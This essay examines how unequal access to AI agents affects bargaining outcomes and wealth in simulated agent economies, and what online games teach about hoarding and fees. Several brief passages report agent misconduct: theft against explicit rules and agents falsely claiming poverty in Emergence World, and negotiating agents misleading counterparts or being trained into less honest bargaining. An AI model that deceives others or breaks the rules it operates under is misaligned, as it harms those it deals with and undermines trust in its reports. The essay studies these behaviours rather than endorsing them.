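The 24-hour day limits how much more time a dedicated player can put in than a casual one, but an owner's spending on agents has no such limit. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) uses its title term for gaps in power and opportunity caused by unequal access to agents. It distinguishes whether someone has an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. The evidence is best on quality, because researchers can make a strong and a weak model bargain over the same goods.

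Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received the budget. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, at five budget levels.

When DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer, bought from a copy of itself, it got 6% off the retail price. When it bought from GPT-3.5, the weakest model, it got 17% off, and the average payment fell by 14%. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the seller earning 14% less, but that figure is the drop in revenue. A seller whose costs were 70% of the original price would lose nearly half its profit. Weak buyers lost less than weak sellers, paying 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have.

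Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts because their agents tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some agents revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Part of the difference arises because an agent with a tight budget can only accept a low price. Even so, wealth does not automatically give buyers an advantage, and a rich owner may have to hide the size of the budget from their own agent to get a good price.

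Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods and owners. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company told its model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100. Their agents then posted offers and made deals without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees then exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

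For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku agents, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku agents. The average price was about $20. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that agents chose which deals to make, so part of the price gap could come from Opus agents finding better opportunities.

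Participants with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale with "fair" in the middle, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Among the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Owners who cannot tell that their agent is getting worse deals have no reason to replace it, so a gap in quality could last even if better models were cheap. A company with records of thousands of purchases would probably notice sooner than someone selling a used bike.

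A larger experiment complicates the idea that the better model wins. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew how much demand to expect negotiated the size and price of an order with a seller who did not. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2.

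| Test | Stronger and weaker model | Cost of the weaker model to a seller | Cost of the weaker model to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 | Price 14% lower | Price 2% higher |
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | $2.68 per item, or 13% of the average price | $2.45 per item, or 12% of the average price |
| Liang and Xu | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini | Share of the gains falls from 62% to 48% | Share of the gains falls from 38% to 35% |

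In two of the three tests, sellers lost much more than buyers did from using a weak model. If that holds elsewhere, owners who sell services through cheap agents could lose the most.

Across companies, however, a model's capability did not predict whether it got the better deal. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model reached agreements that realised nearly all the available value, but it kept only 27% of that value when it sold to the other companies' flagships. Google's model kept 48% as a seller, so a model that finds valuable deals can evidently still be poor at claiming its share of them.

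Patience affected how the agents split the gains from a deal more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told both agents how much of the deal's value each side would lose with every further round. Between the two GPT models, buyers got about 67% of the gains when they lost less from delay than the seller did, and about 26% when they lost more. In a real market, an owner with large reserves can wait longer for better terms than one who needs money today. Wealth could therefore improve an agent's bargaining position even if everyone used the same model. But the factors in the experiment's main comparison together explained only 15% of the variation in shares.

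The owner's instructions may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote their own agents' prompts, and the results varied more than when people negotiated in person. Some differences in skill between people may therefore persist when they delegate to agents.

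### Compute, copies and data

Owners can also pay for more computing. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, it reached agreement sooner but did not get a larger share. Sharp and colleagues expect diminishing returns from extra computing on many tasks. Diminishing returns and falling prices could make good enough agents widely affordable, although the best would still cost more.

If the computing budget is fixed, splitting it among several copies has a cost. *PACE* (2026) expresses this for K agents that discuss a problem over T rounds:

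tokens per turn = (total budget − overhead) / (K × T)

A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word, and overhead is the instructions and message history that each agent has to read. With a budget of 20,000 tokens and an overhead of 2,000 per agent, one agent answering alone has 18,000 tokens left for reasoning. Five agents use 10,000 tokens on overhead, so if they talk for two rounds, each has 1,000 tokens per turn.

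*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared such debates with a simpler method, in which a model answers the same question several times independently and takes the most common answer. With the same token limit, the simpler method did at least as well in 93% of 980 settings. The gap nearly disappeared when the limit was high.

These tests used reasoning tasks. In a market, copies are also useful because each can deal with a different customer. The richest Pardus players had many trading partners, even though everyone faced the same daily limit on actions. An owner with a thousand agents can hold a thousand negotiations at once, whether or not the agents are disguised as belonging to separate owners. Copies may therefore increase the number of deals an owner can make more than they improve the quality of each deal.

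Having more information does not seem to guarantee an agent a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that agents with private information often misled the other side without gaining from it.

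Training could change this. The same study trained a small Qwen model to get better deals, which made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. Data about an agent's own user already matters. In Project Swap, a five-minute chat let agents predict which of two books their user would prefer with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. A company that has served someone for years would know much more. Sharp and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better agents attract more users, whose data makes the agents better still.

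### Earned and unearned concentration

Resources might concentrate simply because some agents do better work than others. In Liang and Xu's experiment, negotiations between two copies of a flagship model realised 99% of the available value on average, compared with 91% for the weakest group. The weakest models also accepted a loss-making contract in 19% of negotiations, which flagship models never did. If customers move to the agents that serve them best, those agents will grow rich, and limiting their growth would leave customers with worse service.

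Trade can also benefit poorer agents. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market, agents could specialise and pay each other to do tasks. The value created per completed task, after computing costs, was 1.58 times as high as when each agent did its own work. Wealth was also more evenly distributed, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42, although 14% of adequate work was underpaid.

An agent can get rich by selling a service that leaves its customers better off, or by controlling access to something scarce, which it can charge for without adding anything. One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if the agent disappeared. Customers of a good translation agent would lose a useful service, while traders who pay a fee to use the only route to a market would be better off if the route became free.

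Rich players in the online game Pardus supplied goods that others wanted, but they also faced limited competition, because high transport costs left many areas with only a few factories and established owners could threaten newcomers. Sharp and colleagues expect cloud providers, financial institutions and large software platforms to gain similar power in economies of AI agents, because they can decide which agents may use their systems.

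Control of access can also be useful. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), GPT and DeepSeek agents competed for a limited number of paid tasks. They began to lend to each other, promise each other access, and trade votes for access. When they elected one agent to allocate the tasks, economic differences grew, but fewer allocations failed and fewer agents went without work for long periods. An allocator that prevents such failures earns at least part of what it receives, so it matters whether others can replace it when it charges too much.

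Some agents gain more by bargaining better, without creating more value. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, the total value of the deals was about the same as when each model negotiated with itself, so the stronger model's extra profit came almost entirely from the weaker one. Competition to bargain better can also reduce total welfare, as it did in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where training both sides together produced aggressive agents and deals that favoured the seller. There is a strong case for rewarding agents that do better work, but only a weak one for rewarding agents that just bargain better.

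An agent's source of wealth can also change over time. It may earn its first profits through good service and then spend them on exclusive rights to data or computing power that its rivals need. If anyone can rent the same model, a lead in quality should fade as rivals upgrade, so a lead that survives the arrival of better rivals suggests that the agent controls access to something they need. But a lead may also last because, as in Project Deal, people with weaker agents don't realise that they should upgrade.

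The source of the gains also determines which remedies could work. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Both would reduce losses from unequal bargaining, but they would not help much against an owner that controls something everyone needs, because even an excellent negotiator has little leverage when there is only one seller. The same paper argues that agents could nevertheless weaken the power online platforms now have over their users.

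## What language-model agents do with money in simulated economies

In experiments with language-model agents, the agents decide for themselves when to work, spend, bet or steal, whereas mathematical models fix their traders' behavior in advance. In the most detailed of these experiments, the agents mostly kept what they had, so inequality persisted without growing. In another, one agent took almost everything within 40 rounds.

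### The Pokhara town experiment

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun simulated Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. They gave 100 agents cash and bank accounts and let them work shifts, buy food, pay each other and visit 762 businesses. Some agents owned a business and could set its prices and pay its wages. Money could enter or leave only through tourists' spending and a government account, and the researchers checked every balance each simulated hour. They accepted 91 of 98 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long. All agents in a run used the same model, usually Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from Alibaba.

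The researchers varied tourist arrivals from one every two hours to six an hour, with these results after two weeks:

| | Fewest tourists | Most tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any transactions | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
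| Gini coefficient among agents | 0.671 | 0.671 | 1.00 |

Revenue rose by more than a million rupees and wages by about 7,000, so workers received less than 1% of the increase. The share of revenue spent on wages fell from 90% to 20%.

Regmi and colleagues conclude that the gains went to business owners, but the money seems to have stayed inside the businesses. Only some agents owned a business, so inequality among agents should have risen if the money had reached the owners' personal accounts. The Gini coefficient did not change, probably because it covers agents' personal balances and leaves out the cash that businesses hold.

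The simulation gave business owners no incentive to raise wages, whereas in an ordinary labour market a busy café that can't find staff has to offer more. Workers also had little chance to ask for a raise. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mainly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could have, and all 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation failed too.

Agents also rarely changed prices. They used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions, and only 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items ever changed price. Flat wages matter more in explaining why businesses kept the gains. The stable prices do not explain it, because higher prices would probably have brought in even more from tourists. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise pay, but they did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from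 the agents' choices and how much from the platform's design.

Agents also kept most of the money they received directly. In nine runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth, to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, the recipients still had 96.7% of it. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The agents may have had little use for extra money, since food seems to have been the main thing they could buy. Even so, spending this weak would remove the equalising force in the Bouchaud-Mézard model.

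When the researchers replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, the Gini coefficient rose by 5.8% and median wealth fell by 23%. Economic actions such as purchases also failed more than twice as often, so some of the difference may come from mistakes rather than a different approach to money.

Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. Agents with memory used it for only about 5% of their actions, and working a shift or buying a meal requires little knowledge of the past. This result rests on only six matched comparisons, which may be too few to detect a small effect.

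### How study length changed the result

After two weeks, the town's wealth ranking looked almost frozen. Longer runs gave a different picture:

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Rank persistence | Agents that moved to a different fifth of the ranking | Gini coefficient | Share of the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 | 58% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 | 54% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 | 51% |

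After 26 weeks, the wealth ranking was still far from a random reshuffle of the starting one, which would have moved 80% of agents to a different fifth. But agents were changing places, and inequality had fallen slightly. In the longest run, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to about 0.643, with nearly all of the fall before week 10.

The agents' ranking after two weeks mostly reflected their starting balances, because that was too little time for wages to change it much. Wages over the two weeks averaged about 2,600 rupees per agent, while the median agent had about 24,000. At that rate, an agent that started with nothing and saved all its pay would need more than four months to reach the median.

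Only five runs lasted longer than two weeks, and the 26-week figures come from a single run that may have been unusual. The general finding that rank persistence is lower in longer runs is better supported, because every 12-week run had lower persistence than any two-week run.

Even 26 weeks may be too short to detect concentration that builds up through trade. The average agent attempted about 13 purchases in two weeks, or about 170 over 26 weeks at the same pace. In the earlier yard-sale example with a 1% stake, the richest agent needed roughly 287,000 trades to get halfway to its final share. The number of transactions is therefore a better guide than simulated time to whether a study has run long enough.

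### A betting market for Claude Opus 4.8

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in two simpler settings. Before the runs, Qian published two predictions and the limits for judging them. One prediction was about how fast agents gain wealth when they bet against each other, and the other was about how a population responds to incentives.

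**Information and wealth.** In the betting experiment, agents bet on the outcome of three coin flips, with a different clue for each agent. All bets went into one pool, which the winners shared in proportion to their stakes. Qian predicted that for any two agents, A and B,

growth of A − growth of B = information of A − information of B

Growth is the average change per round in the logarithm of an agent's wealth. Information measures how far an agent's clue moves its beliefs away from even odds, and a clue that makes the agent certain of one coin flip has an information value of 0.69. The prediction held, with the two sides of the equation never differing by more than 0.046, within the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set.

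Qian then ran a live market in which three agents saw the same coin flip through different sensors. One sensor was always right, one was wrong 10% of the time, and one was wrong 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs.

A small advantage can produce this result because it compounds. Suppose each agent divides its money according to its beliefs. When the sensor with a 10% error rate is right, its user has 90% of its money on the correct side and the perfect-sensor agent has all of it there, so the ratio of the perfect-sensor agent's wealth to its rival's grows by a factor of 1.11. When the sensor is wrong, its user has only 10% on the correct side, and the ratio grows tenfold. Over 40 rounds with four errors, the ratio grows about 440,000-fold. Agents that bet everything on a faulty reading lose even faster.

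Qian also predicted that agents with identical clues would end up equally rich, but they did not in two of the four runs that could be scored. In one of those two, a pair of such agents split their combined wealth 75 to 25. The language model's answers vary randomly, so the two agents sometimes bet differently, and the loser had no advantage to help it win the money back. Chance can therefore make agents unequal even when they share a language model and the same information, as it does in the yard-sale model.

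Pooling information could add to an owner's advantage. In one test, two clues were worthless separately but together revealed the result of a coin flip. An agent that saw both recovered about 90% of the possible value. Clues that did not have to be combined had diminishing returns, so an owner with many agents gains most from pooling when the agents' data are useful only in combination.

**Incentives.** In the second experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. Position 0 was the target and paid a bonus, γ. Another reward rose to a peak of 12g at position 12, where g set its strength. Agents also earned a little for being near others. Qian predicted that

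average distance from the target ∝ V × g / γ

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. The formula requires agents to stay spread out, but they clustered together in all 72 runs, so Qian could not test it.

The agents' response was nearly all-or-nothing. When the bonus exceeded the peak reward, every agent chose the target. When it was smaller, the agents gathered at or near the peak in all but four runs. In three of those they settled close to the target, and in the fourth around position 7. This is not very surprising, since the agents were identical and could read the same table of payouts. For an operator, it suggests that a charge on a harmful activity may do nothing until it exceeds the profit from that activity, and then stop it completely. Agents with different costs would probably stop at different points, making the response more gradual.

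### Scarcity and theft in Emergence World

Agents could run out of resources and die in a simulation by the company Emergence AI. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes five worlds of ten agents each, which had to earn energy to survive under rules that banned theft and hoarding. Four worlds each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also called *Emergence World*, report how the survivors' credits were distributed after 15 days:

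| World | Survivors | Gini coefficient | Credits given to others per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.59 | 4.44 |

All the agents in the Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini worlds died within a week. In the mixed world, the Gini coefficient for the three survivors was 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three agents. By the usual formula, the richest survivor held at least 88% of the three survivors' credits. This does not show that it took credits from others, because the calculation leaves out the seven agents that died.

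Two Gemini agents committed 20 of the 24 thefts in the mixed world. One Claude agent stole twice, although no agent in the all-Claude world stole anything. Emergence AI takes this as a sign that safe agents can learn bad behaviour from others, but two thefts are weak evidence.

Some agents also lied about being poor, telling others that they had no credits and were about to shut down when the ledger showed that they had credits left. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the all-Claude world, more than in any other. In an economy where agents help those in need, these false claims could move money to agents that already have plenty. An operator could catch them by checking balances, but other agents could do so only if the ledger were public.

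These figures come from one representative run per world. Repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes, but the exact numbers varied, so small differences between the Gini coefficients mean little.

### How agents trade

In a double auction, buyers and sellers post offers openly and trade when one side accepts the other's price, as on a stock exchange. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people in such a market quickly settle near the price that balances supply and demand. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated the experiment with agents. Each of 11 buyers had a private maximum price and each of 11 sellers a private minimum. In theory, six trades should take place each round at about $2. The results in the fifth and final round were:

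| Traders | Trades | Spread of prices around $2 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 6 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |

The agents usually improved their offers by one cent at a time. Those running on GPT-5.4 held out for slightly better prices until the gap between the best offers had almost closed, and they lost profitable deals because rounds often ended before they could trade. Gemini agents accepted gaps of about 50 cents. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, came closest to the human result, although the experiment was not designed to test the effect of model size. Struski and colleagues warn against treating high prices as proof of collusion, since agents acting independently may also fail to reach the competitive price.

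Models differ even more when they trade on expectations. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset's dividends justified a price of 60, but the market price rose with the average forecast, so optimistic forecasts could push it higher. People had produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Of the 15 language models tested, four produced a bubble in every run, one did in 40% of its runs, and ten never did.

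Markets with mixed models were harder to predict. When the six agents all used different models, about half of 50 runs produced a bubble, although only two of those models did so on their own. Gemini-3-Flash normally forecast exactly 60, but it began to follow the trend when the other five agents used Qwen3-14B, a bubble-prone model. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini earned 320 in the same position, less than the Qwen agents, so the more capable model did not always earn more.

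The points rewarded accurate forecasts, so Gemini's lead did not come directly out of the other agents' earnings. In a real market, an agent with the same skill could buy before a rise and sell to slower traders. Gemini also recognised the experiment from its training data, which may have helped it.

Agents can also concentrate business by all making the same choice. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied services such as medical treatment, where the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. Four GPT-5.1 buyers chose among four GPT-5.1 sellers. More buyers took part than when people did the same experiment, and prices were lower, but sales were much more concentrated among a few sellers. The GPT-5.1 buyers focused on price and largely ignored sellers' incentives to cheat them.

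In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents with the same preferences all chose the same carrier on the first day. Because that carrier had limited capacity, demand spread to others within days. Sellers of digital services often have no such limit, so the initial concentration could last longer. However, winning most customers does not necessarily make a seller rich. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), competing agents cut prices below cost.

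### Frozen inequality and runaway concentration

None of these experiments has clearly shown runaway concentration of wealth. The Pokhara economy started out very unequal and became slightly less so. Its agents had few ways to turn money into higher earnings, so runaway concentration would hardly have been possible even if they had wanted to get rich.

Differences in information, not wealth, caused the extreme concentration in Qian's live market. The equation for relative growth includes only information, so an agent with a perfect sensor would eventually overtake a much richer rival with a poor one, though this would take longer than overtaking a less wealthy rival. Agents could not buy better sensors, so wealth did not add to the advantage.

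The clearest evidence of self-reinforcing concentration concerns popularity. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose among 48 songs. The average Gini coefficient of the songs' popularity was 0.45 when agents chose independently, 0.71 under weak influence from other agents' choices, and 0.79 under strong influence. If agents choose suppliers in the same way, an early lead could attract more customers and eventually more money, but the agents in this experiment earned no money. Evidence from AITRAP, a live platform, is also limited because it measures activity rather than wealth. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports that the top four agents' share of activity scores there fell from 97.2% to 49.4% after several simultaneous rule changes.

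A small change to Qian's market would test directly for runaway concentration. All agents could start with the same unreliable sensor and the option to buy a better one with their winnings. If early winners pulled further ahead by buying better sensors, but the gap stayed small when the upgrade was free, wealth itself would be causing the concentration.

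## Hoarding and the charges that discourage it

Hoarding means keeping resources without using or trading them. It can harm an economy even if the hoarder earns nothing from it, because it leaves less for everyone else. One of the best-documented cases comes from Ultima Online, a fantasy game that Origin Systems launched in 1997. Players stored so many goods that the game ran short of monsters.

### How Ultima Online's closed loop ran dry

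Simpson (1999), in *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online*, explains that every object in the game consisted of basic resources. A sword might contain two units of metal, and a rabbit two units of fur and one of meat. Resources not in any object sat in a pool. When the game created a monster and its loot, it took the units it needed from the pool. When an object broke or a player used it up, its units went back. The designers wanted a fixed total of resources to prevent the inflation that had plagued similar online worlds.

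The game's designers had not expected players to store so much. One character kept over ten thousand identical shirts in a house. Characters became better at a craft by practising it, so tailors in training made shirts whether or not anyone wanted them. Goods left on open ground disappeared within minutes, but goods in a house were fairly safe, so the resources used to make them stayed out of the pool.

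A small model makes the problem clearer. Suppose the pool starts with 300 units and the game needs 100 units of monsters and loot each week to keep players busy. Players collect all of it, use up 20 units a week and store the rest:

pool next week = pool this week − loot + 20

Loot is 100 units, or whatever remains in the pool if that is less. At the start of week 6, the operator adds 200 units.

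| Week | Pool at start | Loot | Used up and returned | In storage at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 220 | 100 | 20 | 160 |
| 3 | 140 | 100 | 20 | 240 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 280 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 280 |
| 6 | 220 | 100 | 20 | 360 |
| 7 | 140 | 100 | 20 | 440 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 480 |
| 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 480 |

Loot falls until it equals what players use up. The extra 200 units give players two good weeks and a mediocre one, and then all of the units are in storage. Simpson describes the same outcome in the real game, where the designers kept increasing the total but players always kept the resources in their inventories. Meanwhile, the world became boring and players complained loudly.

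The model assumes that players use up the same amount however much they own, since someone with ten thousand shirts doesn't wear out shirts any faster than someone with ten. If players instead wore out 5% of their possessions every week, storage would stop growing at 2,000 units, and one large addition could have solved the problem.

Gold had a similar problem. In *The evolution of UO's economy*, the designer Raph Koster recalls that gold also circulated in a fixed amount at first, although the designers could issue more. Players learning a craft spent their gold on raw materials. It went to the people who gathered those materials and from them to hoarders, who had nothing to spend it on. In a later post, *Does a virtual economy affect player retention?*, Koster says that the resulting shortages drove players away.

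In the first months, players had also found a way to duplicate gold and some goods, so it is hard to tell how the closed loop would have worked without cheating. One designer told Simpson that "counterfeiting destroyed the 'experiment'". But duplication would have flooded the world with goods, so it does not explain why the pool emptied.

### What the open faucet solved

The designers considered taxes, maintenance fees on houses and faster wear, but players strongly resisted any rule that took things away from them. The designers therefore stopped recycling resources. The game began creating them from nothing at a roughly constant rate, and resources in destroyed objects disappeared for good.

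In the example, the game would create 100 units of loot every week regardless of what players stored. Monsters would return, but storage would still grow by 80 units a week, or more than 4,000 a year. The open faucet protected other players from the hoarders, but the operator still had to pay to keep the hoarded objects in the server's database. Simpson reported in 1999 that the server backups were still growing and that the game would eventually need better drains.

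The change seems to have worked better for gold. According to Koster, the exchange rate settled at about 200 gold to the dollar around three months after launch and stayed there for a long time. Large hoards broke up when players quit, because abandoned houses eventually decayed along with their contents. Some departing players gave their hoards to friends, many of whom then lost large sums.

A later expansion made gold easier to collect and removed much of the predation between players, and gold fell to about a hundredth of its earlier value. Because both changes came together, Koster's account does not show how much each contributed. It suggests that the stable period depended partly on players losing things and leaving. In an agent economy, a hoard could last as long as its owner keeps paying the bills.

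In *The F-Words Of MMOs*, a series on massively multiplayer online games, Ludgate (2011) argues that operators should treat equipment as something to use and replace. In EVE Online, for example, players can lose in combat almost anything they build, so manufacturers always have customers. Simpson found that players accept consumption, such as using up the ingredients of a spell, more readily than arbitrary decay. In the model, raising consumption from 20 to 100 units a week would have kept the closed loop running without any new resources.

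### The vendor fee

About six months after launch, Ultima Online added vendors, computer-controlled salespeople that sold goods for players who were offline. The owner stocked the vendor and set its prices. Vendors deducted a running fee from their takings, and a vendor that could not collect its fee quit and took the stock with it.

At first the fee depended on the value of the resources in the goods, regardless of the asking price. Thieves could not rob vendors, so players soon began to use them as vaults by setting prices that nobody would pay. Because every vendor had to be attached to a house, players also put up tents just to get more vendors, which used up valuable land.

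The designers then based the fee on the asking price. Suppose that the fee is 1% a day, and that a sword contains resources worth 10 gold but would sell for 500:

| Owner's asking price | Daily fee on resource value | Daily fee on asking price | Will anyone buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 gold | 0.1 gold | 5 gold | Yes |
| 600 gold | 0.1 gold | 6 gold | Probably not |
| 1,000,000 gold | 0.1 gold | 10,000 gold | No |

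Under the first rule, the owner pays nothing extra for asking an absurd price. Under the second, the owner can still keep the sword by asking 600 gold, but after about 83 days the fees will have reached 500 gold, which is what the sword would have sold for. Simpson reports that the change deterred the practice "dramatically" but gives no figures.

The new fee had a gap because players could put many items in a bag and set one price for all of them. No one would buy a bag of a thousand unwanted shirts for 50 gold, so its owner could store it for half a gold coin a day. The fee therefore discouraged players from storing goods that others wanted, the kind of hoarding that harms other players more. It did much less to discourage hoarding junk, although a worthless shirt takes up as much server space as a valuable one.

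### Self-assessed charges

The second vendor fee closely resembles a property tax that the economist Arnold Harberger proposed in the 1960s. Owners declare the value of their own property and pay tax on that value, but must sell to anyone who offers that amount. Declaring a low value reduces the tax but increases the risk of having to sell at a low price. In *Radical Markets* (2018), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed extending this tax to most kinds of property. Ultima Online differed mainly in letting owners avoid both the fee and the risk of a sale by taking their goods home from the vendor, which a Harberger tax does not allow.

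Suppose an agent holds a reservation for computing time that is worth $60 a month to it. Each month one other agent considers buying it, and that agent's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If the holder declares a price p and pays a monthly charge at rate t, then compared with simply keeping the reservation free of charge, its expected gain is

(chance of a sale) × (p − 60) − t × p

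The chance of a sale is 1 − p/100. The holder does best by declaring p = 80 − 50t, which gives these results:

| Monthly charge | Best price to declare | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 | 20% |
| 20% | $70 | 30% |
| 40% | $60 | 40% |
| 60% | $50 | 50% |

Without a charge, the holder asks $80 for a reservation that is worth $60 to it, and misses buyers who value it at between $60 and $80. With a 40% charge, the holder declares the true value, because the rate equals the chance of a sale at that price. With a 60% charge, it declares too little and may have to sell to someone who values the reservation less than it does. If a possible buyer appeared only once in ten months on average, a 4% charge would be enough to make the holder declare the true value.

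A holder who wants to be certain of keeping the reservation has to declare $100 and, at a 20% monthly charge, pay $20 a month. Such a fee therefore makes it expensive to block rivals, without anyone having to prove the holder's intent.

The approach gives owners less reason to improve property that others can force them to sell, which is why Posner and Weyl favour a tax rate below the one that would produce honest prices. It also requires people to price everything they own, which they dislike. This should be less of a problem for agents, since they can revise a declared value every minute. However, a forced sale in the middle of a long computation could destroy far more value than the declared price covers.

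The charge can also conflict with the aim of reducing concentration, because it moves resources to whoever will pay most, and that may be the richest owner. If a poor agent declares $60 because it can't afford the charge on more, a rich rival can buy its reservation and those of everyone else in the same position. Posner and Weyl would offset some of this by paying the revenue out to everyone, whereas Ultima Online destroyed the gold it collected.

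### Storage caps

A cap limits how much one participant may hold, regardless of its value. Ultima Online capped the contents of bank boxes and the number of objects in a house. Caps are suited to saving server space because they count a shirt and a sword equally, but the designers still had to abandon the closed-loop economy after introducing house limits.

Players could get around a cap by finding more places to store goods. They had already used vendors this way, and one subscription allowed up to five characters in each world. Owners of AI agents can do this more easily, since they can create another account in seconds. A cap is also crude, because a busy merchant with a large stock reaches it before a hoarder with a small one. It works best when the operator can identify owners and few legitimate users need more than the limit.

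### Use-it-or-lose-it rules

An operator can take back what participants do not use instead of limiting how much they hold. *Final Fantasy XIV*, an online game run by Square Enix, does this with houses because the plots they stand on are limited. The game demolishes a private house if its owner does not enter it for 45 days, according to Console Games Wiki's *Player Housing*. Visits by tenants do not count. A house that belongs to a free company, the game's version of a guild, is kept if any member enters it. TechRaptor's *Final Fantasy XIV Housing Demolition To Resume In 6.3* (2022) says the purpose is to free plots for people who might use them.

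Square Enix allocates housing plots in *Final Fantasy XIV* by lottery, so a rich player cannot simply outbid everyone else. TechRaptor's *Square Enix Details FFXIV Housing Lottery System* describes a nine-day cycle, with five days for entries and four for the winners to buy. Losers get their deposit back. Entry requirements reproduced by Icy Veins, a gaming site, allow one entry per character in each period and require a company to have at least four members.

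The demolition rule clears away abandoned houses, but it has not ended the shortage. Raisbeck (2026), in *FF14 to get two major housing updates*, still describes high demand, small supply and widespread criticism of the lottery. One reason is that keeping a house requires only about eight visits a year. A player who enters for a few seconds each time can keep a plot indefinitely, even if someone else would use it every day. A self-assessed charge would identify owners who place little value on their plots, even if they visit often enough to keep them.

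Square Enix also has to suspend the rule when people cannot log in:

- It stopped demolitions in December 2021 and did not resume them until the January 2023 update. Owners who had entered their house at least once during the pause got a fresh timer, while the others had only the time left from before it.
- It paused the timer on North American servers after Hurricane Helene, as GamesRadar+'s *Final Fantasy 14 pauses the MMO's automatic housing demolition process* reports. Lada, writing for the gaming site Siliconera, mentions similar pauses after an earthquake in Japan and wildfires in Los Angeles.
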